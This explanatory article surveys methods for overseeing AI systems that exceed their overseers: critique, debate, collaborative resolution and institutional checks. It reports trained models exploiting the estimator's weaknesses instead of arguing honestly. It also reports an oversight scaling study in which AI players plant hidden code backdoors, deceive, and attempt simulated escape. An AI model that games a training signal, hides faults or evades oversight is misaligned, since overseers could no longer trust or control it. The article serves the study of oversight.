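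False objections can be hard to detect because they may sound expert. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) studies this problem using a collection that includes comments on computer code that sound plausible but that human experts confirmed were wrong. Conference organisers can also test their own AI reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) checked 100 randomly chosen AI reviews from the AAAI-26 conference for invented citations, and also asked participants whether reviews had missed important points or made technical errors.

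### Splitting a task into smaller parts

A person who can't check a long argument may be able to check its parts. For example, an AI system could divide a report into 100 short claims, each with the passage that supports it. But if one claim is false and the person has time to check only ten, chosen at random, they have a 10% chance of finding the false one. Even if they confirm all 100 claims, they could miss that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

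Researchers have designed procedures that direct a person to the parts of a claim most likely to be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal work in which a few human judgments are enough to catch a false claim. One attempt at this is prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system splits a claim into parts and another rates how likely each part is to be true.

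Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI models to do this on questions about long passages. For both roles, they started from a small model with about a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). After each split, the prover chose one part to split further, until the remaining claim was simple enough to check. Larger AI models then replaced the human checker and decided by majority vote.

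The training penalised the estimator by the square of its error. If it gave a claim a 90% chance of being true, the penalty was 0.81 if the claim was false and 0.01 if it was true. In theory, this should favour honest arguments. The training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round, but consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that revealed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the small size of the models doesn't fully explain the failure, but only a test with larger ones could confirm that. The experiment also doesn't show how well people would have judged the final claims.

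### Advisers who try to agree

In debate, each AI system must defend its answer to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which two AI advisers instead looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, examined the evidence and changed their answers if persuaded. The advisers had up to five turns, and then a weaker AI model gave the final answer.

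The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the advisers initially disagreed and exactly one adviser was right, so choosing between their answers at random would score 50%.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.6% |

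Collaboration beat debate by 13 points, but most of the gain came from one pair of advisers. The gain was 21 points for that pair and four for the other. Always taking the better adviser's answer would have done even better, but an overseer would first need to find out which adviser was better.

The judge contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. When both settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge had no disagreement to signal the error. Stronger judges did about three to four points better with debate. The experiment also assumed that the advisers were honest and used no human judges, so it provides little evidence about whether people could catch two systems that agreed on a falsehood.

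### When the system is much stronger than the overseer

A procedure that works today may stop working as the AI system improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how fast this happens, using the Elo ratings familiar from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G in a particular game and the system has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

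1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a system that is 400 points ahead leaves the overseer with about 9%.

A model's skill at a game can grow faster or slower than its general ability. The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separately measured how well it played each role in four games. They estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher.

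| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

In describing the study, Elasky and colleagues note that debate has the highest figure, 51.7%. But a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The judge therefore did little better than guessing at that gap.

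These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each work 90% of the time work together 81% of the time. The researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game but tested only single steps in their experiments.

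Whether the overseer or the system gains more from extra ability also depends on the task. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. More capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding the working ones.

All the players were AI models instructed to deceive or detect deception, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for a human overseer, though the decline as the gap grows is a reasonable warning. Leading AI companies may not depend on such methods yet, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of one using them in production.

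### Changing what institutions ask for

A university can add an oral examination to an essay, in which an examiner questions the student and judges whether they understand what they submitted. Universities have long examined doctoral theses this way. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. A student who has carefully studied an AI-written essay may do well, which is acceptable if the course is meant to test understanding but not writing.

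An editor can check parts of a paper against original records, whether or not they suspect AI use. About one in twenty papers accepted by two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, according to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026). If two of a paper's 40 references are invented, looking up ten at random will find at least one of them 44% of the time, and looking up 20 will find at least one 76% of the time. But the check works only if the author doesn't control the records, and a real reference may still not support the claim attached to it.

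Submission limits reduce the load on reviewers but don't help them identify good work. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. The European Patent Office uses fees instead, charging extra for each claim (a statement of what the patent covers) after the fifteenth. When it introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The United States tried to limit applicants to 25 claims in 2007 and withdrew the rule in 2009 after a legal challenge. Fees and limits change what people submit, but these cases don't show that reviewers then catch more errors.

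Liability gives whoever submits a text a reason to check it first. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier mathematics papers, the company said it took responsibility for the results' correctness. A signature makes it easier to identify the responsible person, but the penalty also has to be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose checking a document costs €200, 5% of documents contain a serious error that the check would find, and only 10% of such errors would otherwise be discovered. Checking saves the submitter money only if the penalty is more than €40,000. Liability also can help the person harmed by an error only after the harm has happened.

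Naito proposes a broader system for patents, court filings and peer review, where mistakes can do serious harm and no mechanical test exists. It starts from the requirement that the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If that workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers covers only 2.6 years of growth.

Naito's system would count features such as pages, claims and references, without judging the content. It would divide each count by the typical figure from before AI writing became common, and multiply together the results above one. An application with twice the usual length and four times the usual number of claims would score 8. Reviewers would work a fixed number of hours, so a surge of submissions would lengthen the queue without reducing the time they spend on each one.

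Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to spend their own time to do so. In one version, a person whose identity had been verified would wait at an office for two hours multiplied by the excess, which could mean 16 hours for the application above. Naito uses this version only to show that such a barrier is possible, and doesn't recommend it because it would be especially hard on disabled people and those in remote places.

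No institution has tried the system. In Naito's simulation, work exceeded capacity a median of three years later with the system than with only hiring and training more reviewers. That result depends on assumed growth rates. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the system would do better than hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the simulated cases.

### Costs and mistakes compared

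| Procedure | Cost per case | What a person must judge | If that person is wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Computing time, plus reading the statement | Whether the formal statement says what was meant | A valid proof supports the wrong claim | In use; KAPPA found errors in three of three papers |
| AI critique | Time to check each objection | Which faults are real and what is missing | Good work fails or bad work passes | Small studies with people |
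| Splitting a task | One short check per part | Each part, and whether together they support the conclusion | One missed part can make the conclusion false | Training failed with small models |
| Collaborative resolution | Two AI advisers, up to five turns each | Whether the agreed answer is right | A shared mistake passes | Tested with AI judges only |
| Oral examination | About 15 minutes | Whether the student understands | A student gets the wrong mark | Long in use |
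| Spot checks | Minutes per record | Whether the record supports the claim | A false claim stays in | Long in use in auditing |
| Submission limits and fees | Very little for the institution | Content, in the usual review | The usual review errors remain | In use; applicants adapt |
| Liability | Little until a dispute | Who was at fault, after the harm | The wrong party pays | In use |
| Naito's system | Automatic counting, plus the usual review | Content, in the usual review | The usual review errors remain | Simulation only |

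The damage from a human mistake also depends on how many people rely on the judgment. An examiner who misjudges a student harms only that student, but a wrong definition in a shared Lean library can affect every later theorem that uses it. Several mathematicians should therefore read each important definition. This adds little work per theorem because they need to do it only once.
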